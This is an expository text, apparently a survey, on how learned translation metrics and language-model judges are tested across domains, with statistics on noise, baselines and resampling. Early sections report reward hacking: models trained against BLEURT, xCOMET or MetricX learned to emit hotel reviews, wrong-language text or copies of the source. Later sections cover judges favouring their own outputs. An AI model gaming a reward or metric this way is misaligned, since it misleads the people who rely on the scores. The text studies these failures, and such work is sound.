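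BLEURT gave a hotel review 0.83 when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation model's training data, which made such text easy for the model to produce. They suspect that BLEURT scored the review highly because its own training data came from similar sources. COMET was more robust as a reward. Training with it raised COMET scores by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, but did not cause a collapse.

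Newer metrics can also give bad translations high scores. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) give an example of a sentence that should have been translated into Chinese but was translated into Korean. The Korean translation scored 97.9 out of 100 on xCOMET and −2.36 on MetricX, whose scale runs from −25 to 0 (best). When the researchers trained language models with such metrics as the only reward, some models learned to repeat the source sentence in certain language directions.

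The proposed remedy adds two checks to MetricX's score. A language detector gives any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25, and a word-matching score penalises missing or added content. Training with this reward raised the translation model LLaMAX3-8B's MetricX score from −7.42 to −5.40, averaged over many language directions. Because MetricX was part of the reward, that gain alone is weak evidence of better translation. Two measures that were not part of the reward also rose, a version of BLEU from 17.27 to 19.49 and the score from a Gemini 3 Flash judge from 57.25 to 67.03, so much of the improvement is probably real.

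Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models serve much the same purpose. On a reward-model benchmark of difficult translation pairs, CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, matched the two best language models on German and beat them on Chinese. Developers therefore have good reason to use translation metrics as rewards, so interference is likely to become more common.

### A system that topped the automatic ranking

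Interference can affect a public ranking, as the 2025 WMT competition shows. For most languages, the automatic ranking combined two prompted judges with three learned metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in the automatic ranking for every human-evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's developers had used xCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA judge as rewards. The ranking used a smaller xCOMET and the same GEMBA method with different language models.

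Human raters liked the system less. For English–Japanese they gave it 79.9, and six other systems scored higher, led by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 85.8. For Icelandic it scored 63.2 and Gemini scored 77.6. It was still a strong system. It came second for Czech and Chinese, and in 10 language pairs it was the best of the small open systems it officially competed against.

Kocmi and colleagues say the rewards may explain the difference, but some of the results need another explanation. For Egyptian Arabic, human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT a score of 3.2 and GPT-4.1 a score of 77.0, but about half of the rated systems scored below 5. These low scores probably came from the use of Modern Standard Arabic, as described earlier, which also affected systems not known to have been tuned on the metrics. For Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++, so learned metrics cannot have inflated that first place.

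The organisers have since changed the procedure. WMT (2026) announced that people would rate all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, and that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking.

### Why a second metric may not help

Developers often respond to interference by evaluating with a different metric. *CRPO* (2025), for instance, describes a training method that uses COMET metrics as the reward, and adds BLEURT as a check because BLEURT is not a COMET metric. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes.

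Suppose a second linear metric weights adequacy at 0.7 and familiarity at 0.3. It scores the two translations from the start of this section 0.70 and 0.80, so it also shows a gain for the less accurate one, though the gain is 0.10 instead of the first metric's 0.30.

COMET and BLEURT rank translations of the same sentence similarly, with a correlation of 0.75 in Pombal and colleagues' English–Chinese data. When the researchers selected English–German translations by BLEURT, the COMET score rose from 84.90 to 85.20, but chrF fell from 68.19 to 66.44. To a developer who checked only COMET, the rise would have looked like independent confirmation that the translations had improved. For English–Chinese, selecting by either metric slightly lowered the other's average, but the sentence-level comparison with chrF showed the same kind of distortion for both.

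A high correlation between two metrics does not prove that they share a bias, because good metrics also correlate when both are right. COMET's correlation with chrF was 0.67, not much lower than with BLEURT, yet selecting translations by COMET lowered chrF. Testing for a shared bias requires human ratings, to show whether the metrics still agree with each other on translations that people would score differently.

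Combining metrics has the same limit. In their preliminary WMT report, Kocmi and colleagues warned that learned metrics correlate with one another, and that some teams might have tuned their systems on the judges as well.

### MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human ratings. They learn how the interfering metric normally relates to other metrics, then use that relationship to replace its distorted scores. They tested the correction on Tower-v2-MBR, a system in the 2024 WMT competition that used COMET to select its translations. The system came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

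1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET. In the main experiment, these came from Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four scores.
4. Score the translations of every system in the comparison with those four metrics, and have the forest predict a COMET score for each translation.
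5. Average the predictions for each system and rank the systems by them.

For example, suppose translations with a certain set of scores from the other four metrics usually get 84 from COMET. If a COMET-selected translation has the same four scores but gets 88 from COMET, MintAdjust replaces the 88 with about 84.

The table compares MintAdjust with uncorrected COMET and with a plain average of the other four metrics' rescaled scores. All comparisons involve Tower-v2-MBR. The strong systems are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

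| Agreement with people | COMET | Average of other metrics | MintAdjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole systems, all rivals | 0.8277 | 0.8190 | 0.8278 |
| Whole systems, strong rivals | 0.6775 | 0.6757 | 0.6846 |
| Single translations, all rivals | 0.4955 | 0.4978 | 0.4956 |
| Single translations, strong rivals | 0.4458 | 0.4509 | 0.4551 |

The system figures are soft pairwise accuracies, and the others are the share of translation pairs that the metric orders as people do. Across all rivals, MintAdjust scored almost the same as the metric it was meant to correct. It improved the system comparison in seven language pairs, but a drop from 0.814 to 0.715 for English–Ukrainian cancelled those gains. Against strong rivals it gained 0.007, but this is based on only 32 system comparisons.

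Switching to another metric did no better. Over all rivals, CometKiwi and MetricX both reached 0.8219 and xCOMET 0.8199, all slightly below COMET itself.

Other versions of MintAdjust did better. The best reached 0.8656, using only reference-based metrics as inputs and training on translations from all the other systems. That score is probably optimistic because it was the highest of 18 versions on the same test data. The plain average also rose to 0.8457 with reference-based metrics, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better inputs.

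MintAdjust also assumes that testers know which metric the developers used and have translations from a system that did not use it. The other metrics must be less distorted than the interfering one, or the prediction will contain the same bias. The usual relationship between the metrics must also hold for the new system. If a real improvement raises the COMET score but not the other metrics' scores, MintAdjust will remove the gain as if it were inflation.

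### Shared pre-trained models

A system can produce output that a metric scores highly even if its developers never used the metric. If the system and the metric start from the same pre-trained language model, they may represent some sentences in the same wrong way. The metric may then fail to detect the system's mistakes.

Yan and colleagues' experiments offer indirect evidence, because they compare metrics with one another. COMET and UniTE, another learned metric, are both built on XLM-RoBERTa, while BLEURT is built on BERT. Training an English–German system to raise COMET increased UniTE by 11% but BLEURT by only 2%. However, metrics built on the same model can still have different faults. BERTScore is also built on BERT in these experiments, but its scores collapsed when the BLEURT-trained system began writing hotel reviews.

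Shared training data could have a similar effect, as suggested earlier for the X-ALMA system.

### Judges that favour their own text

Language-model judges can cause interference in the same way as COMET. When Pombal and colleagues used the fine-tuned judge Prometheus 2 to select Chinese–English translations, the average Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

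A judge may also favour text that it wrote itself, even if it was not used for selection or training. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which judges gave higher scores to outputs from their own model family. Those scores may be correct, because a strong model is likely to be both a good writer and a good judge. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) therefore use the term self-preference only when a judge scores its own outputs higher than others that people consider equally good. They also fine-tuned models to recognise their own text, and found that self-preference grew with the ability to recognise it.

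The 2025 WMT data allow a similar check, because GPT-4.1 and Command A served as both judges and translation systems. The table gives their scores for English–Czech from the preliminary report and the human scores from the final one.

| System | People | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 91.5 | 83.8 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 87.1 | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.8 | 89.7 | 84.2 |
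| Command A | 76.4 | 82.5 | 78.2 |

GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 0.3 points above Shy-hunyuan-MT's, although people scored them 6.3 points lower. This looks like self-preference until one checks the other judge. Command A had written neither set of translations, and it put GPT-4.1 ahead by 0.5 points. The two judges' errors can be separated like this:

self-preference = own lead according to the judge itself − the same lead according to another judge

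For GPT-4.1, this gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 against Shy-hunyuan-MT and −1.8 − 0.4 = −2.2 against Gemini. Neither result is a sign of self-preference. Both judges overrated GPT-4.1, so the cause must be something they share.

This small check covers one language pair, and its human scores come from a single annotator who rated only half of the test set. The subtraction also assumes that the two judges use the scale in roughly the same way. It cannot detect a bias towards a certain style that both judges share, so human ratings remain the better control.

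### Judges that favour their students

Many developers train new models on text written by a stronger model. If that model later judges the results, it may favour the new model because the new model has picked up its style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favoured models trained on the judges' outputs. It also treats a judge as a risk if it comes from the same family as the model that generated the data.

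A tester can control for quality by having two judges compare the same answers. Suppose models A and B each write training data for one student, both students start from the same base model, and A and B then judge the students' answers. If A prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and B prefers A's student in 45%, answer quality cannot explain the gap of 15 percentage points, because both judges read the same answers. One or both judges may favour their own student, or their preferences may differ for an unrelated reason. A third judge with no link to either student, or a sample of human ratings, can help distinguish these explanations.

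Preference leakage is easy to miss because developers don't always disclose which model wrote their training data. It can also differ from one generation of systems to the next, as developers switch to newer models to write the data.

### Image scores built on ImageNet

Image generation has a well-known case of the same problem in a metric that uses no human ratings. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower is better. It runs both sets through Inception, a network trained to sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, and compares the averages and spread of the features that the network computes. For a single feature, the formula is

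FID = (*μ*ᵣ − *μ*₉)² + (*σ*ᵣ − *σ*₉)²

where *μ* is the average, *σ* is the standard deviation, and r and g stand for real and generated images.

Because the features come from a classifier, they mostly reflect what distinguishes ImageNet categories. Suppose a feature responds to bow ties. Its average is 0.30 in real portraits and 0.10 in generated ones, with the same spread in both, so it adds 0.04 to the distance. A developer could reduce that 0.04 to zero by keeping more of the generated portraits that have bow ties, even if every face looks as unnatural as before.

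In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues selected generated images so that Inception's top predicted categories occurred as often as they did in the real images. FID fell substantially, although the images were no better.

They also describe a case where nobody set out to lower FID this way. A version of the image generator FastGAN used a network pre-trained on ImageNet during training. It reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, another generator, but people rated its images as worse. The FastGAN version had probably learned to match the kind of features that FID measures. Recomputing the distance with features from a network not trained on ImageNet categories can reveal this gap between FID and human ratings, unless the generator's developers used that network too.

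## How should a test on held-out domains be designed?

Duplicated items, metric interference and domain shift can each make a metric look better in a test than it will be in use. Whether a test exposes these problems depends on what is new in the test data. Testers who can retrain the metric can measure the effect of an unfamiliar domain directly by leaving that domain out of training. Those who have only a finished metric or a prompted judge must compare one domain with another, which takes more care over systems, raters and rating noise.

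### What each split rules out

In this table, each row keeps everything that was new in the rows above it, so the tests get stricter from top to bottom.

| Also new in the test data | What a good result rules out | What could still inflate the result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (random split) | Memorised ratings of single outputs | Familiar source texts or questions |
| Source texts or questions | Memorised answers, or knowledge of which texts are hard | Familiar systems |
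| Systems | Recognition of certain systems' style | Cues that work only in this kind of text |
| Domains | Reliance on those cues | The habits of one group of raters |
| Raters | Reliance on those habits | Guidelines and blind spots that both groups of raters share |

The rows can give very different results. Singh and colleagues' judges lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy when the maths questions were new as well as the answers. In speech, *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) reports that predictors had difficulty with new speakers and listeners, and with new systems when the recordings came from a separate listening test. The best team reached a rank correlation of 0.939 on the competition's main test set, which included some new speakers, systems and listeners. That set was still in-domain by Huang's definition because it came from the same listening test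 as the training data.

Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, give an extreme example from outside text evaluation. They introduce COMPASS, a score that estimates whether two pretrained models will work well together, either when an image model is connected to a text model or when two models' weights are averaged to make one model. For comparison, they trained simple predictors on facts about each pair, such as the models' family, size and pretraining method. The table gives the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results.

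| Held out of training | Connected models | Averaged models |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the pairs | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| One model family or base model | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| One whole pretraining method | 0.46 | −0.54 |

COMPASS, which has no fitted parameters, scored 0.91 and 0.70. The trained predictors did better on random splits, but their predictions were misleading for averaged models with an unfamiliar pretraining method. Their only information about each method was its label, so they had little basis for a prediction when the label was new. A metric built on a language model has much more information about an unfamiliar text, so its performance should drop less.

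Part of the −0.54 may also come from scoring the predictions for all the held-out groups together. Suppose people's average ratings in three domains are 60, 70 and 80, and a useless metric always predicts the average of its training data. If each domain is held out in turn, the metric predicts 75, 70 and 65 for them, which reverses the human order. Testers should therefore calculate agreement within each held-out domain and then average the results.

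### Leaving out one domain at a time

The procedure below adapts the one in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), a study of image classifiers.

1. Sort the rated data into domains and remove duplicated items. Keep all versions of a source text in one domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz took this precaution with a dataset in which each domain shows handwritten digits at a different angle, and used each digit in only one domain.
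2. Set one domain aside, including its texts and ratings.
3. Split each remaining domain into 80% for training and 20% for tuning.
4. Train the metric and make every choice on the remaining domains. This includes the learning rate, the saved epoch, the conversion to the human scale and any cut-off. For a judge, it also includes the wording of the prompt.
5. Score the held-out domain once.
6. Train a second version in the same way, but replace some of its training data with ratings from the held-out domain. Keep the test items out, and keep the total amount of data the same.
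7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other domain, and make all the choices again each time.

For each domain, the result is

**agreement loss** = agreement of the version trained with the domain − agreement of the version trained without it

Both versions are tested on the same items with the same ratings, so a difference in difficulty between domains cannot cause the loss. Duman and Dirik's speech experiment was close to this design. If the added ratings come from the same raters and systems as the test ratings, the second version can also learn patterns specific to those raters and systems. Holding out some raters and systems in step 6 prevents this.

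### Where to make the tuning choices

Step 4 is easy to get wrong, because the settings that work best on the training domains may not work best on a new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings for nine training methods on seven image datasets. They chose the settings that did best on spare items from the training domains, on each training domain when it was held out in turn, or on spare items from the test domain. They repeated the study three times with new random choices and trained 45,900 networks in all.

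The table gives the accuracy of two methods on new domains. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that predict the label the same way in every domain. Coloured digits is an artificial dataset in which the relation between picture and label changes from domain to domain.

| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
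|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare items from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Spare items from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On the coloured digits, IRM's accuracy ranged from 36% to 70% depending only on how the settings were chosen. IRM beat ordinary training on average only when its settings were chosen using the test domain. Researchers who tuned on the test domain without disclosing it could have presented IRM as the better method.

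Most of these differences come from the coloured digits dataset. Without it, ordinary training averages 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%, so it hardly matters which domains are used for tuning. The choice matters most when the relationship between inputs and labels changes, such as when new raters apply a different standard.

For Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the best way to choose settings depends on how the domains are related. Spare items from the training domains are a good guide if the new domain resembles them. Holding out each training domain in turn makes more sense if all the domains are like draws from one larger population, but it leaves less data for each training run. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses spare training-domain items to keep test information out of the choice, and acknowledges that they may not be the best guide. It also cites evidence that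 choosing settings by accuracy in the weakest group can work much better than choosing them by average accuracy. For a metric, that would mean choosing the version that does best in its weakest training domain.

Testers usually choose the tie threshold for tie-aware pairwise accuracy on the test set itself. This tuning is easy to overlook because the threshold is part of the agreement measure. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether it is fair to metrics that give only a few distinct scores. They added tiny random noise to the scores of one such metric, GEMBA-MQM. The noise contained no information about quality, but on data without human ties the noisy version ranked second while the original ranked second to last.

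Setting the threshold on other data did not solve the problem, because the ranking then depended on how many ties those data had. In the WMT test sets that Perrella and colleagues examined, 15% to 53% of pairs were tied. A measure without a threshold, such as DiIanni and Deutsch's correlation of score differences, is therefore easier to compare across domains.

### Why a test domain wears out

A domain stops being held out once developers use its results to choose between versions of a metric. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions on one domain, and chance shifts each result by about 0.02. If these errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will look about 0.037 better than it is, or about 0.05 better if there are 100 versions. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all versions are tested on the same items and their errors partly coincide. But it can still be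 as large as the improvements that papers report.

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned on the test domain, they limited each method to 20 evaluations, one for each combination of settings, and used only the final saved version of each network. They still didn't consider the results a valid benchmark. They also mention adding random noise to every reported result, so that developers learn less about the test set each time they evaluate on it.

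A simpler precaution is to set aside one or two rated domains and use them to test only the final version of the metric. Developers could also report how often they consulted each test domain, which would help readers judge the results. Public test sets become less informative over time even if each team uses them only once, because teams adopt methods that worked for others.

### The same systems and raters in every domain

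Many testers have a finished metric that they cannot retrain. They have to compare its results on familiar and unfamiliar domains, and anything else that differs between the domains can then look like an effect of the domain. Suppose each human rating is the translation's quality plus the rater's leniency. Then

measured score advantage = real score advantage − (leniency of the news raters − leniency of the medical raters)

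In a crossed design, the same people rate both domains, and the same systems translate every domain. Using the same raters cancels out their leniency when the domains are compared. If the news raters were different people and 10 points more lenient, the measured score advantage would be −10 even if the metric treated both domains alike. If the systems differed, one domain might have newer systems, whose style is absent from the metric's training data, or systems of nearly equal quality, which are hard for any metric to rank.

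Schmidt and colleagues' three-domain comparison was crossed in this way, but Zouhar and colleagues' biomedical study was crossed only within documents. One person rated all the translations of a document, so that rater's leniency could not change how the systems ranked within it. But different people rated the WMT data, so differences in leniency could still affect a comparison of score levels between the two domains.

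Raters tend to use the whole scale regardless of quality, so someone who rates all the news translations on Monday and all the medical ones on Tuesday may give both the same average even if the medical translations are much worse. Mixing the domains in every session avoids this.

In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) mixed their items in this way to study the effect of context. Ten professional translators rated Korean translations in three conditions: alone, in a document translated by one system, and in a document combining translations from several systems. Each rater received random tasks from all three conditions without knowing which was which. Every translation appeared in all three conditions, so differences between texts also cancelled out when the conditions were compared.

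A test of domains can't go that far, because each text belongs to only one domain. A crossed design also cannot remove difficulties a rater has with one domain in particular, such as trouble understanding the technical terms in the plant logs. Having a subject expert rate a small sample would reveal such difficulties.

### How rating noise hides a loss

Even with the same raters everywhere, people may agree with each other more in one domain than in another. Let *t* be the average rating that a very large group of similar raters would give an output. The observed rating is *h* = *t* + *e*, where the noise *e* is unrelated to both *t* and the metric's score *m*. The noise then adds nothing to the covariance of *m* and *h*, but it does increase the standard deviation of *h*:

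correlation(*m*, *h*) = cov(*m*, *t*) / (σₘσₕ) = correlation(*m*, *t*) × σₜ/σₕ

Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that isn't noise, σₜ²/σₕ². Therefore

**observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability**

The effect can be large enough to hide a serious loss:

| | News | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reliability of the ratings | 0.49 | 0.81 |
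| Square root of reliability | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Observed correlation | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The metric is much worse on medical abstracts, but the test shows almost no difference because the news ratings are noisier. Similarly, the metrics' weakness on plant logs became visible when Schmidt and colleagues averaged segments in groups.

To correct for the noise, the tester needs to know the reliability. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, shows how to estimate it from a single round of ratings:

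reliability = 1 − (average noise variance of an item's mean rating / variance of the mean ratings across items)

For an item with *k* ratings, the noise variance of the mean is the variance of those ratings divided by *k*. Suppose each translation has three ratings with a variance of 306 (a standard deviation of about 17.5 points). The noise variance of the mean is then 306/3 = 102. If the mean ratings have a variance of 200 across translations, the reliability is 1 − 102/200 = 0.49. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

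Cumlin checked the method by splitting the ratings of speech, films and music into halves. The estimate from one half closely matched the correlation between the two halves. For example, the two values were 0.798 and 0.801 for 4,974 speech recordings. The square root of the reliability is the highest correlation a metric can reach. The next table gives this limit for a speech predictor, DNSMOS Pro, on different kinds of recordings. The last column is the observed correlation divided by the limit.

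| Recordings | Observed correlation | Highest possible | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

The drop between the filtered recordings and those with bursts shrinks from 0.54 to 0.40 after correction for noise. The rest comes either from a real weakness in the predictor or from how similar the recordings are in quality.

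The correction doesn't remove that second effect. Suppose a metric's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points in every domain. In a domain where the true quality of the translations has a standard deviation of 10 points, the true correlation is 10/√(10² + 5²), or 0.89. In a domain where true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is 0.71, although the metric is just as precise. Testers should therefore report the spread of the ratings and the size of the metric's errors as well as the correlation.

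Corrected figures can also be unstable when reliability is low. An observed correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.78 if the reliability is 0.20, but 0.64 if it is 0.30. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the observed correlations and the reliabilities alongside the corrected values. The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation but only a rough approximation for rank measures such as Kendall's tau.

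Collecting more ratings is safer than applying a large correction. Raising the reliability of the news ratings from 0.49 to 0.81 would take about 4.4 times as many ratings per item, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The formula treats only disagreement among raters as noise, so neither method helps with mistakes that all the raters make.

### Baselines that show what the test can detect

A correlation of 0.54 means little by itself, so a test needs at least three baselines.

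Human agreement measures how consistent the ratings are, but a metric can exceed it. If two similar groups rate the same items, the correlation between their average ratings equals the reliability of those averages. A perfect metric would correlate with either group's averages at the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.49, a perfect metric would reach 0.70. The metric in the news example, with a correlation of 0.56, would therefore seem to outperform people even though it is far from perfect.

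The human baseline also has to cover the same task as the metric. The four judges that Almaghout and colleagues tested sometimes matched people at scoring translations, but all were much worse at marking where the errors were. Two people's marks overlapped with an F1 of 0.45, while the judges' marks overlapped with people's with an F1 of 0.30 or 0.31.

The simplest baseline is a metric that gives every translation the same score. It ties every pair, so its tie-aware accuracy equals the share of pairs that people rated as equal. In the WMT test sets, this would range from 0.15 to 0.53. An accuracy of 0.55 is therefore strong evidence of skill in the test set with the fewest ties, but almost none in the one with the most.

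Sentinel metrics are learned metrics that lack information needed to judge quality properly. Perrella and colleagues trained one on source texts alone and another on translations alone, using WMT ratings and the same kind of language model as COMET. They then added both to the WMT 2023 results for Chinese–English. The table ranks the metrics by Pearson's correlation, and metrics that a significance test couldn't separate share a rank.

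| Metric | Rank, all translations compared | Rank, same source only |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 2 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 3 | 11 |
| Sentinel, source only | 4 | 14 (last) |
| GEMBA-MQM (prompted judge) | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |

When the test compared translations of different sources, a metric that does not use the translation as input outranked COMET. Some sentences are harder to translate, for instance because they are long or full of names, so the source alone helps to predict the rating. This cue cannot help when the test compares only translations of the same source. Under that test, the prompted judge, which had not been trained on WMT ratings, rose to first place.

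Perrella and colleagues suspect that the leading learned metrics use the same cue as the source-only sentinel. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores had a correlation of 0.750 with the sentinel's scores and 0.650 with human scores. Some of the similarity to the sentinel may come from training similar models on much the same data.

A cue such as length may predict translation quality in news but not in medical abstracts. If testers compare translations of different sources, a learned metric that relies on this cue can agree better with human ratings in news, even if it ranks translations of the same source equally well in both domains. Comparing only translations of the same source removes most of this problem, but not all. In DiIanni and Deutsch's data, the sentinel that sees only the translation still ranked between 6th and 16th, depending on the agreement measure. Testers should therefore run the sentinels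 in every domain and check by how much the metric outperforms them.

### Domains as the sampling unit

A test on 10,000 medical translations can give a precise result for medical texts, but it covers only one new domain, so it can't show how much the loss varies between domains. The loss can vary widely, as it did between the two French test sets of Cooper and colleagues.

If σ_D is the standard deviation of the loss between domains, σ_I is the sampling error within each domain, and *D* is the number of domains, the average loss has a standard error of

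√((σ_D² + σ_I²) / *D*)

Collecting more segments reduces only σ_I. The table assumes that σ_D is 0.06 and that σ_I is 0.02 with 1,000 segments.

| Held-out domains | Segments in each | Total segments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 0.023 |

Quadrupling the number of segments barely helps. Spreading the original 4,000 over twice as many domains helps much more and needs no extra ratings.

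The same principle applies to confidence intervals. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested several versions of it on three summarisation datasets. They calculated a 95% interval for a metric's agreement with people from half of the systems and documents, then checked whether it contained the result for the other half. It did 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only the documents, and 82% to 98% of the time when they resampled both systems and documents.

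Resampling only documents supports claims about new documents for the same systems, while resampling both documents and systems also supports claims about new systems. Adding documents helps little when most of the uncertainty comes from the systems. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), scoring many additional documents with the metrics narrowed the confidence intervals by 12% to 14% when both were resampled, but by only 1% to 6% when only the systems were.

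A claim about new domains therefore requires resampling whole domains:

1. Calculate the loss in each of the *D* held-out domains.
2. Draw *D* domains at random with replacement, so that some may occur twice and others not at all.
3. Average their losses.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

With few domains, this interval is too narrow. Three domains, for example, give only ten different combinations to draw. An interval based on the *t* distribution, which allows for small samples, is safer.

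In Duman and Dirik's five speech datasets, the losses in rank correlation were −0.02, 0.10, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.28, an average of 0.17. The bootstrap gives an interval of about 0.06 to 0.27 for this average, and the *t* distribution gives 0.00 to 0.34. So even with thousands of rated recordings, the average loss in new domains could be almost zero or very large. Both calculations also treat the five datasets as a random sample of speech domains, which they are not.

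To conclude that there is no meaningful loss, the tester has to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and then show that the actual loss is smaller. An interval that includes zero is not enough. Kim and colleagues set a margin of 3 points. Coherent documents averaged 86.11 and mixed ones 86.93, and the test ruled out a difference of more than 3 points. They also checked that people could notice the mixing. When asked directly, raters picked the coherent passage as one translator's work in 87.3% of trials, so the scores were not close merely because raters couldn't see the difference. But the 18,420 ratings cover only 23 documents in three domains, so they too are much better evidence about those documents than about documents in general.

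### A worked test plan

Suppose a translation agency wants to use a finished metric, trained on WMT ratings, for all the kinds of text it handles. The agency would use the metric to choose between translation systems and decide which translations a person should check.

1. **Set the limits.** Before collecting ratings, the agency decides that it can accept a loss of up to 0.10 in corrected correlation and a shift of up to 3 points in the scores.
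2. **Choose the domains.** It draws six domains at random from a list of its regular work, such as contracts, machine manuals and discharge letters. It adds recent news as the familiar domain and keeps one more domain in reserve.
3. **Collect translations.** Six systems, none of them tuned with the metric, each translate 60 segments from all seven domains. This gives 2,520 translations.
4. **Collect ratings.** Three people rate each translation, and the same three rate all six translations of a segment. Every rater works on all the domains in mixed order. At 78 seconds per rating, the 7,560 ratings take about 164 hours.
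5. **Run the baselines.** The agency scores the translations with the metric, chrF, a constant and both sentinels.
6. **Calculate agreement.** For each segment, it subtracts the segment's average from the six ratings and from the six scores. Only differences between translations of the same source remain. It correlates these differences within each domain, estimates their reliability and corrects for noise.
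7. **Calculate the score shift.** It converts the metric's scores to the human scale with a formula fitted on separate news ratings, and compares translations that people rated about equally good.
8. **Average over domains.** It subtracts each new domain's agreement from the agreement on news, then calculates the average loss and its interval from the six results.

If the loss varies between domains with a standard deviation of 0.06, the 90% interval will extend about 0.05 on each side of the average. The agency can then confirm that the loss is within its limit only if the measured average is below about 0.05. Any error in the news result affects all six differences equally, so it is worth rating some extra news segments.

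| Result | What it means | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss clearly below 0.10 and score shift below 3 points | The metric works about as well on the agency's texts as on news | Use it to choose systems, and keep the news cut-offs |
| Loss clearly below 0.10, but scores 10 points too low | The ranking holds and the scale has moved | Use it to choose systems, but set new cut-offs |
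| Loss clearly above 0.10 | The metric often misranks translations in new domains | Choose systems by human ratings |
| Interval runs from below 0 to above 0.10 | The test is undecided | Add domains before adding segments |
| Almost no loss in five domains and 0.40 in the sixth | The average describes none of the domains well | Exclude the sixth, and test each new kind of text before using the metric on it |
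| The translation-only sentinel does nearly as well as the metric | The metric may be judging fluency and ignoring meaning, or the test cannot tell the difference | Add translations that are fluent but wrong, and test again |
| Agreement on news is far below the published figure | Newer systems or different raters have already lowered it | Have the same raters score some old WMT translations |

If the metric agrees well with the agency's raters on the old translations, the newer systems probably caused the low figure. If it agrees poorly even on those, the raters probably apply a different standard from WMT's, and that difference will also affect every result in the new domains.

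## What can be done with few or no new human ratings?

The agency's test plan calls for 7,560 new ratings, which is more than many teams can afford. A team with no ratings can still check whether its texts differ from the metric's training data, although that won't show how wrong the scores are. With about 200 ratings of randomly chosen outputs, a team can correct an average score, but those ratings do little to improve the metric's ranking of outputs.

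### Warning signs that need no ratings

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways to detect that a model's new inputs differ from its training data. One is a domain classifier. To apply it to a translation metric, the tester mixes equal numbers of segments from the metric's training set and the new domain, trains a classifier on half of the mixture to tell the two sources apart, and tests it on the other half. If the domains are alike, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. On 1,000 test segments, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance.

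The best detector in their experiments used a model's outputs instead of its inputs. They ran an image classifier on old and new images and tested whether its predicted probabilities had the same distribution on both. The equivalent for a metric is to compare its scores on news with its scores on medical abstracts. Lower scores on the abstracts would show that something has changed, but not whether the translations are worse or the metric scores them too low.

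Neither check measures the metric's error. A classifier can separate medical abstracts from news by drug names alone, even if the metric works equally well on both. Rabanser and colleagues point out that shifts in real data are often harmless and nobody can calculate the error on new data without labels. The checks also miss any change in the raters' standard, as in the English–Russian experiment, where the texts stayed the same.

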